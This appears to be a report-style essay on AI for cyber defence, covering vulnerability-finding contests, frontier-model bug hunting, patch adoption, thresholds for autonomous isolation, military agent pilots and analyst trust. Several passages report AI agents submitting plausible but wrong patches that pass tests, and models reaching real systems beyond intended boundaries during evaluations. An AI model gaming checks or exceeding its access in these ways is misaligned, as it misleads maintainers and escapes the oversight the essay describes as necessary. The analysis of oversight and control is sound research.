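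Together the systems found 86% of the planted flaws and patched 68%, up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 real flaws and produced 11 patches for them. The average cost was about $152 per task, not per repaired flaw, and teams took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. All 11 patches were for Java programs. CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery* reports that none of the six real flaws in C were patched. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws and 12 patches from the same final.

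These totals combine the work of seven systems, several of which broke down. Team Atlanta scored 393 points, nearly 80% more than the runner-up, Trail of Bits, largely because its system kept working to the end. The systems in second and third place stopped scoring partway through, probably because of Wireshark, whose compiled test programs take up about a terabyte of disk. The system in last place submitted more than 1,200 proofs for a single flaw before its central computer ran out of memory.

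To find out how hard the tasks were, Zhang and colleagues ran simple tools on them in a laboratory. Ordinary fuzzing found 34 of the 63 flaws. When given a crash to start from, a minimal patching agent repaired 31, and Claude Code, a general-purpose programming agent, repaired 33. A system that did only this, but reliably, would have finished in the top three. The contest therefore rewarded reliability as much as ingenuity, which is reasonable for a defender that has to run unattended.

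The language models helped find flaws that fuzzing missed. Fuzzing alone found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs must follow stricter rules. Six of the seven systems found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing had not. Some of these could be reached only through compressed or encoded data, which a model can produce after reading the code but random changes to an input almost never will.

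### What a crash or a passed test proves

A crash can confirm a suspected software flaw within seconds, and anyone can repeat the test. A network defender rarely gets such clear confirmation. If it disconnects a computer that it suspects has been compromised, it may never learn whether there was an intruder, and it cannot rerun events to see what would have happened otherwise. Being able to repeat tests quickly also makes the base-rate problem much less serious. Hardly any of the millions of inputs a fuzzer tries reveal a flaw, but the system can rerun each suspicious one and discard those that do nothing.

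The contest's failures show how much the systems depended on this feedback. The finalists and the two laboratory agents all failed on seven planted flaws in Java. Four of these made the program loop forever instead of crashing, which gave little indication of where the fault lay. Zhang and colleagues conclude that automatic patching gets sharply worse without a crash report. Defenders of live networks usually have no such report, because a quiet intruder doesn't break anything.

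Passing tests is weaker evidence that a patch is correct than a crash is that a flaw exists. A patch that cut every caption to ten bytes would stop the image viewer from crashing, and it would pass any set of tests in which no caption was longer than that. *PatchIsland* (2026) calls a patch "plausible" if it stops the crash and passes the functional tests, and distinguishes plausible patches from semantically correct ones. This is why DARPA's organisers checked the patches by hand after the contest.

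In the laboratory, patches that passed every automatic check were often wrong. Experts rejected 20 of 53 such patches from Claude Code (38%) and 26 of 57 from the minimal agent (46%). One patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced wrong colours at the edges of pictures. Another removed an instruction to free memory, so the program leaked memory instead. The agents commonly dealt with endless loops by adding an arbitrary limit on the number of repetitions, without fixing the cause.

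The better contest systems made fewer such errors. About 16% of Team Atlanta's patches and 21% of Trail of Bits' were wrong. The more accurate systems tested each patch against several crashing inputs, fuzzed the repaired program or had a language model criticise the patch. However, tests only sample a program's behaviour, and very little software has been mathematically proven to meet its specification.

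The agents in these tests ran on models from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. But wrong patches were still a problem in October 2026, when Bressers (2026) interviewed a researcher who co-wrote a new study of AI-written patches, in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*. The title gives only a rough failure rate and doesn't distinguish patches that leave the flaw unfixed from those that break something else.

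### Frontier models in 2026

Language models can now find software flaws, a task that once took purpose-built contest systems. On CyberGym, an academic benchmark, they found under 20% of the vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published the most detailed figures on what language models find in real software.

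The web browser Firefox is a good test case because Mozilla already checks it thoroughly. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in all of 2025. Soon afterwards, Mozilla tested a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of the browser. These figures are more convincing than most because Mozilla's developers judged the findings and repaired the code.

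Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on a programme that began in April 2026, includes Mozilla's 271 fixes. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous to release publicly, so it gave access to about 50 partners that maintain important software. In the first month, the partners found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. By October, the programme had verified at least 129,000 flaws of all kinds, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

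Outsiders cannot check most of that total, because companies often repair their own products without announcing it. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, published in June, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) objected that almost none of the flaws reported so far had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details. He also denied that Mythos was better at this work than other models. Withholding details of an unpatched flaw is reasonable, since attackers could use them, but it means that the programme's largest numbers depend on the participants' own reports.

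Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes the company's own system, codenamed MDASH, which it built with several former members of Team Atlanta. According to SecurityBrief Asia, researchers used it to find 16 flaws in Windows, which Microsoft then fixed in a monthly security release. Ten were in the kernel, the core of the operating system. MDASH also found all 21 flaws planted in a sample driver that Microsoft had kept private, and raised no false alarms.

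### Where the delay now lies

A patch protects nobody until the people who maintain the software accept it, release it and persuade users to install it. For open-source software, Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of how far its findings have got. On 2 November 2026 it stood as follows:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
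| Confirmed as valid in that review | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, including 3,225 sent without outside review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

The numbers fall most at the steps that need people. Outside firms had reviewed 17% of the candidates, and maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic says that human review limits the rate, and that no one has yet reported many of the confirmed flaws.

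VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) disputes the count, putting the number of fixes at only 217 and pointing to 1,654 duplicates. VulnCheck has an interest in the subject because it sells vulnerability data, but its figures are genuine. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that Anthropic's public ledger marks 217 findings as "fixed", while maintainers have released fixes for 629, whether or not they answered the report. It also notes that the 94% rate of valid findings applies only to those the outside firms reviewed. Many of the reports are recent, with the ledger growing from 2,736 entries in early September to 7,349 in early November, so the share patched should rise as maintainers work through them.

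Daniel Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations. In an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) said AI reports are easy to generate, hard to process and rarely accompanied by fixes. Each one takes hours to days to assess, and good reports take longer than bad ones. Once a developer has confirmed a flaw, repairing it is usually quick. Stenberg also cited an estimate by the company Contrast Security for one large business application. Scanning it cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, and having engineers spend half an hour on each would cost $128,000.

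Much of that time goes on deciding whether a genuine bug is also a security problem. According to VulnCheck, curl's developers had decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner were not vulnerabilities, had confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine. This is consistent with the 94%, because the outside firms count a bug as valid even if the maintainers are unlikely to fix it, for example because attackers could not normally reach the faulty code. A crash proves that a bug exists, but judging its importance requires knowing how people use the program, which is the same kind of local knowledge that intrusion detectors lack.

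Maintainers also lack time to write and check repairs. In May Anthropic reported that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked the company to report flaws more slowly. Businesses that used Claude Opus 4.7 on their own code patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems by the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). These organisations have paid staff and can decide what to change in their own code, whereas volunteers maintain much open-source software and have to judge reports from strangers.

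Better-prepared reports help. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot with six open-source projects, in which GitHub and Microsoft used MDASH and cut thousands of raw findings to 99 checked, private reports. The security company Trail of Bits supplies a proposed patch with many of its reports. Of the 2,036 potential bugs it had reported in 70 codebases, maintainers had merged fixes for 466 (23%), and fixes for another 213 were awaiting a decision. The 23% is almost twice Anthropic's 12%, though the mix of projects and the age of the reports also affect such rates. Cornelißen runs a smaller service that checks every finding before reporting it, and says projects have fixed 80% of its 120 findings.

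In all these open-source programmes a maintainer still decides whether to accept a patch, so automatic repair has little delegated authority, even though it does very well in tests and already works on real software. The rate of plausible but wrong patches is a sound reason to keep this review. It also means that faster models will not speed up repairs much unless they take over some of the checking.

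There are further delays after a maintainer accepts a repair. Some fixes reach a project's main development code but not the released versions that people run. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses these "backport gaps". Organisations then have to test and install the new version carefully, because a faulty update can also cause an outage. Jim O'Neill, then deputy secretary of the US health department, told the audience at the 2025 final that patching takes 60 to 90 days in most industries and an average of 491 days in health care, where hospitals cannot simply restart their equipment. The 45 minutes that the contest systems took to produce a patch are a tiny fraction of that time.

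Attackers can use the same delay. By convention, researchers publish a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch appears, to give users time to update. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents are weakening this protection because they can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic plans to introduce a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws in January 2027. By O'Neill's figures, most industries take at least twice that long to patch.

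## When the system may act without a human

Maintainers of open-source software still approve each patch that an AI system proposes, and network owners are just as cautious about letting software act on live machines. In 2018 Dowse judged that the trust needed to remove the human in the loop was out of reach. Detection, planning and repair have all improved since then, yet in September 2026 Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote that defence by AI agents was still not ready to be relied on, as reported by Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Systems have gained capability faster than permission to act because a better detector only makes an alarm more likely to be right. Whether software should act on the alarm also depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how much damage an intruder would do before a person arrived.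 Both depend on the organisation, and better software does little to change them.

### The action threshold

Suppose a detector estimates a probability p that an intruder is using the accounts clerk's computer. The software can isolate the computer at once or wait for an analyst. Let C be the cost of isolating it when there is no intruder, and L the loss if nobody stops a real one. During the wait for the analyst, a real intruder causes a fraction d of that loss. Assume for now that the analyst is always right and costs nothing.

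If the software acts at once, the organisation loses C when the alarm is false, so the expected cost is (1 − p)C. If the software waits, the organisation loses dL when the alarm is true, so the expected cost is pdL. Neither figure includes the cost of isolating a computer that an intruder really does control, because the analyst would isolate it too. Acting at once is better when (1 − p)C is less than pdL, which is the same as

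p > C ÷ (C + dL)

Suppose a wrongful isolation costs $20,000 in lost work and an unchecked theft costs $180,000. If half the damage is done before the analyst arrives, the threshold for immediate isolation is 20,000 ÷ 110,000, or about 0.18. If a quick analyst limits the damage to 5%, it is 20,000 ÷ 29,000, or about 0.69. An alarm with a 54% chance of being real, like those calculated earlier from Dowse's figures, would justify immediate isolation in the first case but not in the second. An organisation that hires a night shift therefore has less reason to let the system act alone, because analysts will reach alarms sooner.

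| Case | C | d | Act at once if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow review | $20,000 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| Quick review | $20,000 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| Nobody ever reviews the alarm | $20,000 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Quick review, but mistakes cost a tenth as much | $2,000 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Slow review, and one error isolates 1,000 computers | $20,000,000 | 0.5 | 0.996 |

Adding a cost of $100 for each analyst's review lowers the thresholds in the table by less than 0.01. Analysts' mistakes matter more. If the quick analyst overlooks one real intruder in ten, and each missed intruder does the full damage, the threshold falls from 0.69 to 0.43. But the threshold rises if the software's own action often fails, as commands sometimes did in the Swedish test.

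The formula needs accurate inputs, but few organisations have written down what an hour without each machine would cost them. The probabilities are also unreliable. Khanna and colleagues found that a setting meant to be right 98% of the time was right only 90.8% of the time a week later. An error of that size would rarely change the decision about one clerk's computer, but it would rule out any action with a threshold of 0.996.

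### Reversibility and reach

The NCSC suggests judging the risk of an automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. All but predictability are components of C. Impact and criticality determine the harm to each machine, reach multiplies that harm by the number of machines affected, and reversibility determines how long it lasts. Predictability concerns whether anyone can estimate C beforehand.

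Designers can lower C, the harm a mistake does, without improving the detector. They can block one suspicious connection instead of isolating the whole computer, or have an isolation expire after an hour unless an analyst renews it, so that even an unnoticed mistake ends. In the table, cutting C to a tenth strengthens the case for acting at once as much as making the analyst ten times slower. The Swedish agents' mistakes did so much harm largely because the agents had no way to reverse an action. Reversal doesn't undo everything, though, since staff who should have been paid overnight will still be paid late if the clerk's computer is reconnected in the morning.

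Limits on reach address repeated mistakes, which the formula misses because it treats each alarm separately. If the software misclassifies a routine update as an attack on one computer, it will probably do the same on a thousand. A simple safeguard is to let it isolate, say, five machines an hour and require approval for more. But a defender may need to isolate hundreds of machines at once to stop a fast-spreading worm, so there also has to be a quick way to reach someone who can lift the limit.

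Blame also raises the threshold. Chismon argues that defenders, unlike attackers, often cannot tell whether an action worked, and that they act on live systems, where a patch can take down remote access or a firewall rule can break a business function. A person therefore has to weigh each action and answer for it. Chismon adds that some board members would see little difference between an attack that takes down the company's IT and a defensive mistake that does the same, except that they can reprimand the defender. A manager who expects to be blamed will give a wrongful isolation more weight than the harm it does to the company. Weighing it three times as heavily raises the slow-review threshold from 0.18 to 0.40.

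### When automated action did the damage

The Welchia worm of August 2003 is an early case of software that fixed machines and harmed the networks around them. Another worm, Blaster, had begun spreading through a flaw in Windows a week earlier. Welchia entered computers through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, downloaded and installed Microsoft's patch, and restarted the machine. Its unknown author had chosen a sensible repair, but each infected computer searched for others by sending many network probes, and the traffic clogged whole networks. Welchia disrupted Air Canada's check-in systems and the US Navy and Marine Corps intranet, and in September it interrupted the State Department's system for checking visa applicants. The people who ran these networks had not agreed to the repair, and nobody could call it off. The worm's only limit was an instruction to delete itself at the start of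 2004.

McAfee's antivirus software was authorised to quarantine files without human approval. In April 2010, after a faulty update, it mistook svchost.exe, an essential part of Windows XP, for a virus and quarantined it. Affected computers restarted repeatedly or lost their network connections. Quarantining a file is normally among the easiest actions to reverse, but a computer without a connection could not download the correction, so staff had to repair many machines by hand.

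The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 was much larger. CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs deep inside Windows, and the company regularly sends it small files that describe new kinds of attack. One of these files made the software check a 21st input value when it had been given only 20, so it read memory it should not have and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had already crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments. Technicians had to start many of the machines in a special mode and delete the file by hand.

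By the definitions used here, this was a failure of automation, because the crashes did not result from a decision made by software. It bears on autonomy because an autonomous defender needs the same deep access to the same machines. It also shows why reach matters, since the faulty file would have done little harm if CrowdStrike had first sent it to a thousand computers and waited an hour. The company has since begun releasing such files in stages. Both this failure and McAfee's show that an undo function has to keep working after the action it is meant to reverse, because in each case the remedy depended on the machines that the fault had disabled.

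### What commercial products already do alone

Companies already sell software that isolates machines and disables accounts without human approval. Automatic attack disruption, a feature of Microsoft's Defender suite, combines alerts from email, accounts and devices. When it finds strong evidence of an attack in progress, such as ransomware (software that encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment), it can disable the account involved or make other computers refuse connections from the affected machine. Customers can exempt particular accounts and devices, and analysts can reverse its actions. Microsoft reported in October 2023 that containing compromised accounts had saved more than 6,500 devices from encryption since that August.

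Darktrace, a British company, takes a narrower approach. Its software learns how each device usually behaves and can temporarily block connections that depart from the pattern while the device's other work continues. Customers can require approval for every action, or let the software act alone only at night and at weekends. That schedule makes sense under the formula because at three in the morning there may be no analyst on duty, which raises d, and few employees to interrupt, which lowers C.

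These products have real delegated authority, which most of the research agents do not. But that authority covers only a short list of containment actions, and it is hard to tell how well the products use it. Microsoft's figure of 6,500 devices counts only successes. Buyers also need to know how many healthy machines and legitimate users the software cut off, and vendors rarely publish those numbers.

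In the nearest published result, 98.9% of the alerts that Khanna and colleagues' system marked as malicious at its strictest setting were malicious. That is well above the 0.69 needed to isolate the clerk's computer in the quick-review case. On this evidence, software is accurate enough to isolate an ordinary workstation without a human. But at that setting the system missed nearly half of the malicious alerts, which people would still have to deal with. The figure covers only the labelling of alerts, and nobody measured how much disruption isolating the machines would have caused.

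### Army Cyber Command's agents

US Army Cyber Command, which runs and defends the Army's part of the Defense Department's network, has been testing how much authority to give AI agents. In April 2026, more than a dozen technology and security companies joined it in an exercise about continuous cyberattacks during a crisis in the Indo-Pacific. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, told reporters afterwards that the Army would fall further behind if it used AI only to augment people, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses*.

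That month the command also set up Task Force Lexington, a group of about ten people who build and train agents. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* reported that by August, 17 teams that used agents were searching the department's network every day. Eubank said that humans were still responsible for all risk and that the command had not let any agent take a risk on its own behalf. Each agent has a job that a person would otherwise hold, such as host analyst, and must meet the same training standard.

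An agent's authority is supposed to grow with experience. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) describes agents working first in a sandbox, a closed test environment, and then on the Army's network, where people check what they do and gradually loosen the restrictions. A governance board decides which routine tasks an agent may carry out unsupervised. However, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) quotes Eubank as saying in October that all work was still "human-in-the-loop".

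The Army seems to use "in the loop" loosely. Strictly, a human in the loop approves an action before it happens, whereas a human *on* the loop watches and can step in. Eubank told a conference in August that people were "in and on the loop", according to AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI*. Ceder writes that the teams of agents checked in with human teams daily. That supervision is probably enough for an agent that only reads logs, but a daily check-in would come far too late for one that disconnects servers.

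Granting an agent authority task by task, based on its record, is sensible, but the record has to be long. If an agent takes 300 actions without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Eubank has said that no agent had strayed and that one could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. Both claims are encouraging, but they don't establish how often the agents make mistakes.

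### Project Griffin

The Army wants to go further with a pilot called Project Griffin, and asked companies for proposals in August. The system, called IRON (Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node), would take in alerts from the Army's sensors, separate real threats from false alarms and carry out the response. IC News' *Army seeks Project Griffin* gives isolating machines and blocking malicious traffic as examples of responses. IRON would act through the Army's existing security tools, including Microsoft Defender, and its commands would fall into seven groups, from temporary firewall blocks to patching.

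The controls that the Army asked for match the problems described above quite closely, as DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* sets out:

| Control | What it does | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable confidence thresholds | Administrators set how sure the system must be before each level of response | Confidence scores that match real frequencies |
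| Audit trail | Records every action, with a service ticket for each | Someone with time to read the tickets |
| Master kill switch | Stops pending autonomous actions at the higher levels within seconds | Someone noticing before the actions take effect |
| Undo function | Reverses commands that the agents have triggered | A working connection to the affected machines |

The thresholds are the most important of these, because they let the Army demand more certainty for a server than for a laptop, and change the figure at night or during an operation. But they depend on accurate scores. If the scores have drifted, a threshold of 95% gives much less protection than the administrator intended. The other controls wouldn't reveal this, so someone would have to compare the tickets with what had really happened. The kill switch and the undo function limit damage after a mistake, but neither would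 have done much for a computer that crashed in July 2024 within moments of receiving CrowdStrike's file.

The Army received more than 100 submissions and narrowed them to ten companies, then two. In late October it named Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology, an American technology supplier, for work worth $2.6 million in total (Harper, 2026, *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*). That is less than a quarter of the cost of DPASA, DARPA's survivable-system project in the early 2000s. The money will pay for a prototype, and the Army has left open how much the prototype may do without a human. In August, Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, spoke of agents responding together with a human operator "or perhaps in the future, even autonomously", and acknowledged open questions of policy and law.

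Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, also worried that agents with their own flaws would give attackers more to attack. Sok called an OpenAI model's attack on the machine-learning company Hugging Face a "reality check".

### Rules on autonomy in cyberspace

Defense Department Directive 3000.09, the best-known American rule on military autonomy, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force by autonomous weapons. Both its 2012 and 2023 versions exclude autonomous systems for cyberspace, so it leaves the Army free to decide whether a person must approve isolating a computer.

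The European Union's AI Act has a similar gap. It requires human oversight of AI systems that serve as safety components in critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply, but under its preamble, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count. Both exclusions have good reasons, since cutting off a laptop is far less dangerous than firing a missile. But an agent that defends a power station's control network can cause a blackout by isolating the wrong machine, and a rule based on the software's purpose can miss that risk.

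Older laws set a firmer limit at the edge of the defender's own network. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the UK's Computer Misuse Act make it a crime to access other people's computers without authorisation, and neither has a general exception for defenders. A company may let an agent isolate its own machines, but not delete stolen files from an intruder's server or patch a stranger's computer, as the Welchia worm did. When the FBI removed intruders' back doors from hundreds of privately owned American email servers in 2021, it first got a court's permission, and it did not patch the underlying flaws.

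An agent that chooses its own actions has to know where the company's systems end, which is hard when the company rents its servers and its employees work on their own phones. Martin notes that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and keys. The evaluations tested attacking skill, so they don't measure how often a defensive agent would stray, but they do show that instructing an agent to stay inside a boundary is a weaker safeguard than a technical barrier.

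### The argument from speed

The main argument for removing people from the loop is that attacks have become too fast for them. Dowse made this argument under the heading of velocity, and officials now make it more urgently. Sok said that the Army responds "at the human speed" and needs to respond at machine speed. The UK plans to build a national system of defensive agents called Cyber Shield. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reports the NCSC's reasoning that attackers with AI can cut reconnaissance and the search for flaws from weeks to minutes. According to Computer Weekly, the proposed agents would find weaknesses and defend against them without necessarily needing a person.

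A faster attack means a larger d in the formula, and for some attacks the argument is plainly right. In 2022 the software company Splunk timed ten families of ransomware as they encrypted almost 100,000 files. The typical time was about 43 minutes, and the fastest family needed less than six. An analyst who takes an hour over each alert will finish after the files are encrypted, so d for that computer is close to 1. But the defender's time to respond starts when it could first have detected the intruder. Ransomware crews usually spend hours or days inside a network before they encrypt anything, and software that catches them during that period leaves time for a person to decide.

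The NCSC's own findings in November provide a broader argument against relying on speed. It had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, many of them using freely available attack software built for security testing. The tools worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. Yet none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and the NCSC concluded that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). If an intruder cannot get in through an unpatched server or a forgotten key, nobody has to decide in seconds whether to isolate a system. The attacks were also noisy and so easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that later tools might be stealthier.

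A critic quoted by SecurityBrief UK saw the same tension in the Cyber Shield proposal. The NCSC acknowledged that many attacks succeed because of old systems, late updates and weak access controls, but proposed autonomous agents to fix those problems. The criticism is fair but incomplete. Organisations have not followed the advice about updates for decades, and if people will not do this work in time, that is a reason to automate it.

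A test published a week after the November findings suggests that good practice may not be enough. The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network with the NCSC's help, followed many recommended practices and planted no flaws in it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards against misuse switched off, took over the network in all twelve attempts, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The typical attempt cost $168. However, the network had no defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. The NCSC thought such attacks would probably be detectable.

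Even here, the fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes. An analyst who checked a good alarm within an hour could still have interrupted most of the attack. At that pace, the danger is that an alarm goes unread until morning. An organisation can reduce that danger by staffing a night shift, using software to investigate alerts, or allowing the system to isolate a workstation until an analyst is available.

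After the test, the NCSC urged organisations to take whatever they could off the internet and to patch what remained within hours. Most industries take 60 to 90 days, according to figures O'Neill gave in 2025. Patching within hours leaves little time for testing, so an organisation that follows the advice will have to let software install many updates without a person checking each one. The case for speed is therefore strongest in routine maintenance, where the action is known in advance and mostly needs automation. Welchia and CrowdStrike also did their damage in routine maintenance, which is a reason to update a few machines first, confirm that they still work and keep a way to undo the update that doesn't depend on those machines.

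## How operators come to rely on the system

Even when an organisation lets its software isolate computers, the analysts who work with it decide how far to rely on it. They can ignore its advice, reverse its actions or approve whatever it proposes. Researchers therefore have to measure analysts' trust, which they can do by asking analysts how much they trust a tool, or by counting how often analysts follow it when it is right and when it is wrong. The few experiments with security analysts have been small. They suggest that analysts often had good reason to distrust their tools, and that they use a tool far more when they can check its work quickly.

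### Disuse and over-reliance

In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) described two ways people get reliance wrong. Disuse is neglecting automation that would help. Misuse, or over-reliance, is depending on automation when one should not, for example by failing to monitor it. They found that false alarms commonly cause disuse, often because designers set the alarm's threshold without considering the base rate.

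Lee and See (2004) argued in *Trust in Automation* that trust should be calibrated and should also have good "resolution", meaning that it should vary with the automation's performance. If a tool is excellent on office laptops and poor on cloud servers, an analyst who trusts it equally on both has poor resolution, even if that level of trust is right on average.

Suppose a team receives 100 alerts a day, ten of them real attacks, and has a tool that correctly classifies 90% of the attacks and 90% of the harmless alerts. The tool marks 18 alerts as malicious, nine attacks and nine harmless alerts. The team's five analysts have 40 working hours a day between them. Investigating an alert takes an hour and always gives the right answer.

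| How the team uses the tool | Attacks missed per day | Harmless alerts treated as attacks | Analysts' hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 6 | 0 | 40 |
| Accepts every verdict | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Checks all 18 alerts marked malicious and a random 22 of the rest | 0.7 | 0 | 40 |

The team that ignores the tool has time for only 40 alerts, so on average it finds four of the ten attacks. The team that accepts everything misses one attack but disrupts nine legitimate users a day. The third team avoids those disruptions and has about a one-in-four chance of finding the attack that the tool dismissed. Better resolution would raise that chance, because the analysts would spend the 22 hours on the kinds of alert that the tool handles worst.

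Disuse lets more intruders through in this example, but over-reliance can become much more harmful without anyone noticing. If a change in the network cut the tool's accuracy to 60%, the team that accepts every verdict would miss four attacks a day and treat 36 harmless alerts as attacks. The team that checks would see on the first day that most of the alerts marked as attacks were harmless.

### Whether distrust is the main obstacle

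Abbass, Leu and Merrick (2016), in *A Review of Theoretical and Practical Challenges of Trusted Autonomy*, conjectured that lack of trust was the main obstacle to autonomy. If so, a good deal of research should go into the relationship between people and machines. Their review covers sensors that would let a machine detect a person's state, and the question of how a machine could judge whether to trust its operator.

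The rival explanation is that operators distrust these systems because the systems are unreliable. Dotterrer and colleagues call technical limitations and security weaknesses the main causes of the lack of trust. Operators cannot interpret an agent's decisions or predict how it will fail, and attackers may be able to manipulate it. On this view, better engineering would increase trust more than better relations with the operator would.

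The two explanations overlap. Abbass and colleagues put reliability first in their account of how trust develops, so a lack of trust may itself result from poor reliability. Dotterrer and colleagues accept that distrust also does harm of its own, because organisations that distrust agents delay using them and so never gain the experience they need to write sensible rules.

To separate the effects of unreliability and distrust, researchers could give some groups of analysts tools of differing reliability with the same interface, and other groups the same tool with different interfaces. If analysts use the more reliable tools more, unreliability was an obstacle. If they reject a tool with a long record of success, or accept its verdicts only when they are presented differently, distrust is a separate obstacle.

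Such an experiment has to count responses to right and wrong advice separately. Suppose analysts follow 60% of the advice from a tool that is right 90% of the time. They might be following 60% of both the right and the wrong advice, which would mean their trust had nothing to do with the quality of the advice. Or they might be following two-thirds of the right advice and none of the wrong, which would show good judgement along with some disuse.

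The evidence so far partly supports each side. Operators would have been right to distrust the agents in the Swedish test, which were worse than no defence when facing the guided attacker, and the five language-model designs that dismissed at least 40% of attack alerts. But companies already let commercial products disable accounts without approval, so lack of trust does not stop them from delegating narrow, reversible actions.

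### Reliability, stated confidence and errors

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested how false alarms affect the people who use a detector. Participants judged whether simulated alarms were real. Half of the alarms were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. The group with more false alarms took 40% longer, and its median precision (the share of the alarms they called real that were real) was 47% lower. The groups did not differ significantly in how many of the real alarms they recognised.

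The higher share of false alarms could explain the whole fall in precision, even if the second group judged the alarms as well as the first. Someone who correctly classifies 80% of real alarms and 80% of false ones will have a precision of 80% when half of the alarms are false, and only 39% when 86% are. The slower work is better evidence that false alarms wear people down. But the participants had to classify the alarms, so the experiment could not show whether they would have begun to ignore them, as Parasuraman and Riley would predict.

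How confident a tool sounds also affects how much people rely on it. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) had 34 people with varied backgrounds classify emails as phishing or legitimate, and 24 people with computer science training, none of them professional analysts, look for intrusions in network data. Everyone worked on some examples alone and on others with a language model.

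In both the intrusion and phishing tasks, people working with the model did better on average than people or the model alone. In the intrusion task, participants found 59% of the attacks alone and 75% with the model, but they always worked alone first, so practice may explain part of the gain. In the phishing task, the odds that a participant followed the model's advice were nearly five times as high when it gave a definite verdict as when it hedged. A confident tone is useful only if the model is more confident when it is more likely to be right, but Khanna and colleagues found that a model is almost always certain of a verdict it has reached by reasoning.

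Across both tasks, participants corrected a wrong answer after good advice 28 times, kept a wrong answer despite good advice 14 times, and gave up a right answer after bad advice eight times. They rejected a third of the advice that would have corrected them. Tariq and colleagues do not report how often participants resisted bad advice, so the figures do not measure how well they could tell good advice from bad. The models were Llama 2 and GPT-4, both now very old.

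Trust also changes after people see a tool fail. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues asked students to look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs, with help from an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even a reliable one, unless the researchers explained why it might err. The explanation restored trust and reliance even when neither was warranted. The students were not security analysts, but the result suggests that a vendor who explains a failure can restore customers' confidence without making the next failure less likely. Telling analysts which other alerts the same fault affects would help more, because they could distrust the tool on those alerts and keep using it for the rest.

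### How much explanation helps

Explanations are the most commonly proposed way to calibrate trust. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four kinds. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each kind of explanation. One kind was a bar showing the AI's confidence, and another was a reason of two or three sentences. The third was a counterfactual, which stated what would have changed the AI's recommendation, for example if the traffic had come from an address not on a list of known threats. The fourth showed the confidence bar and revealed the reasons on request.

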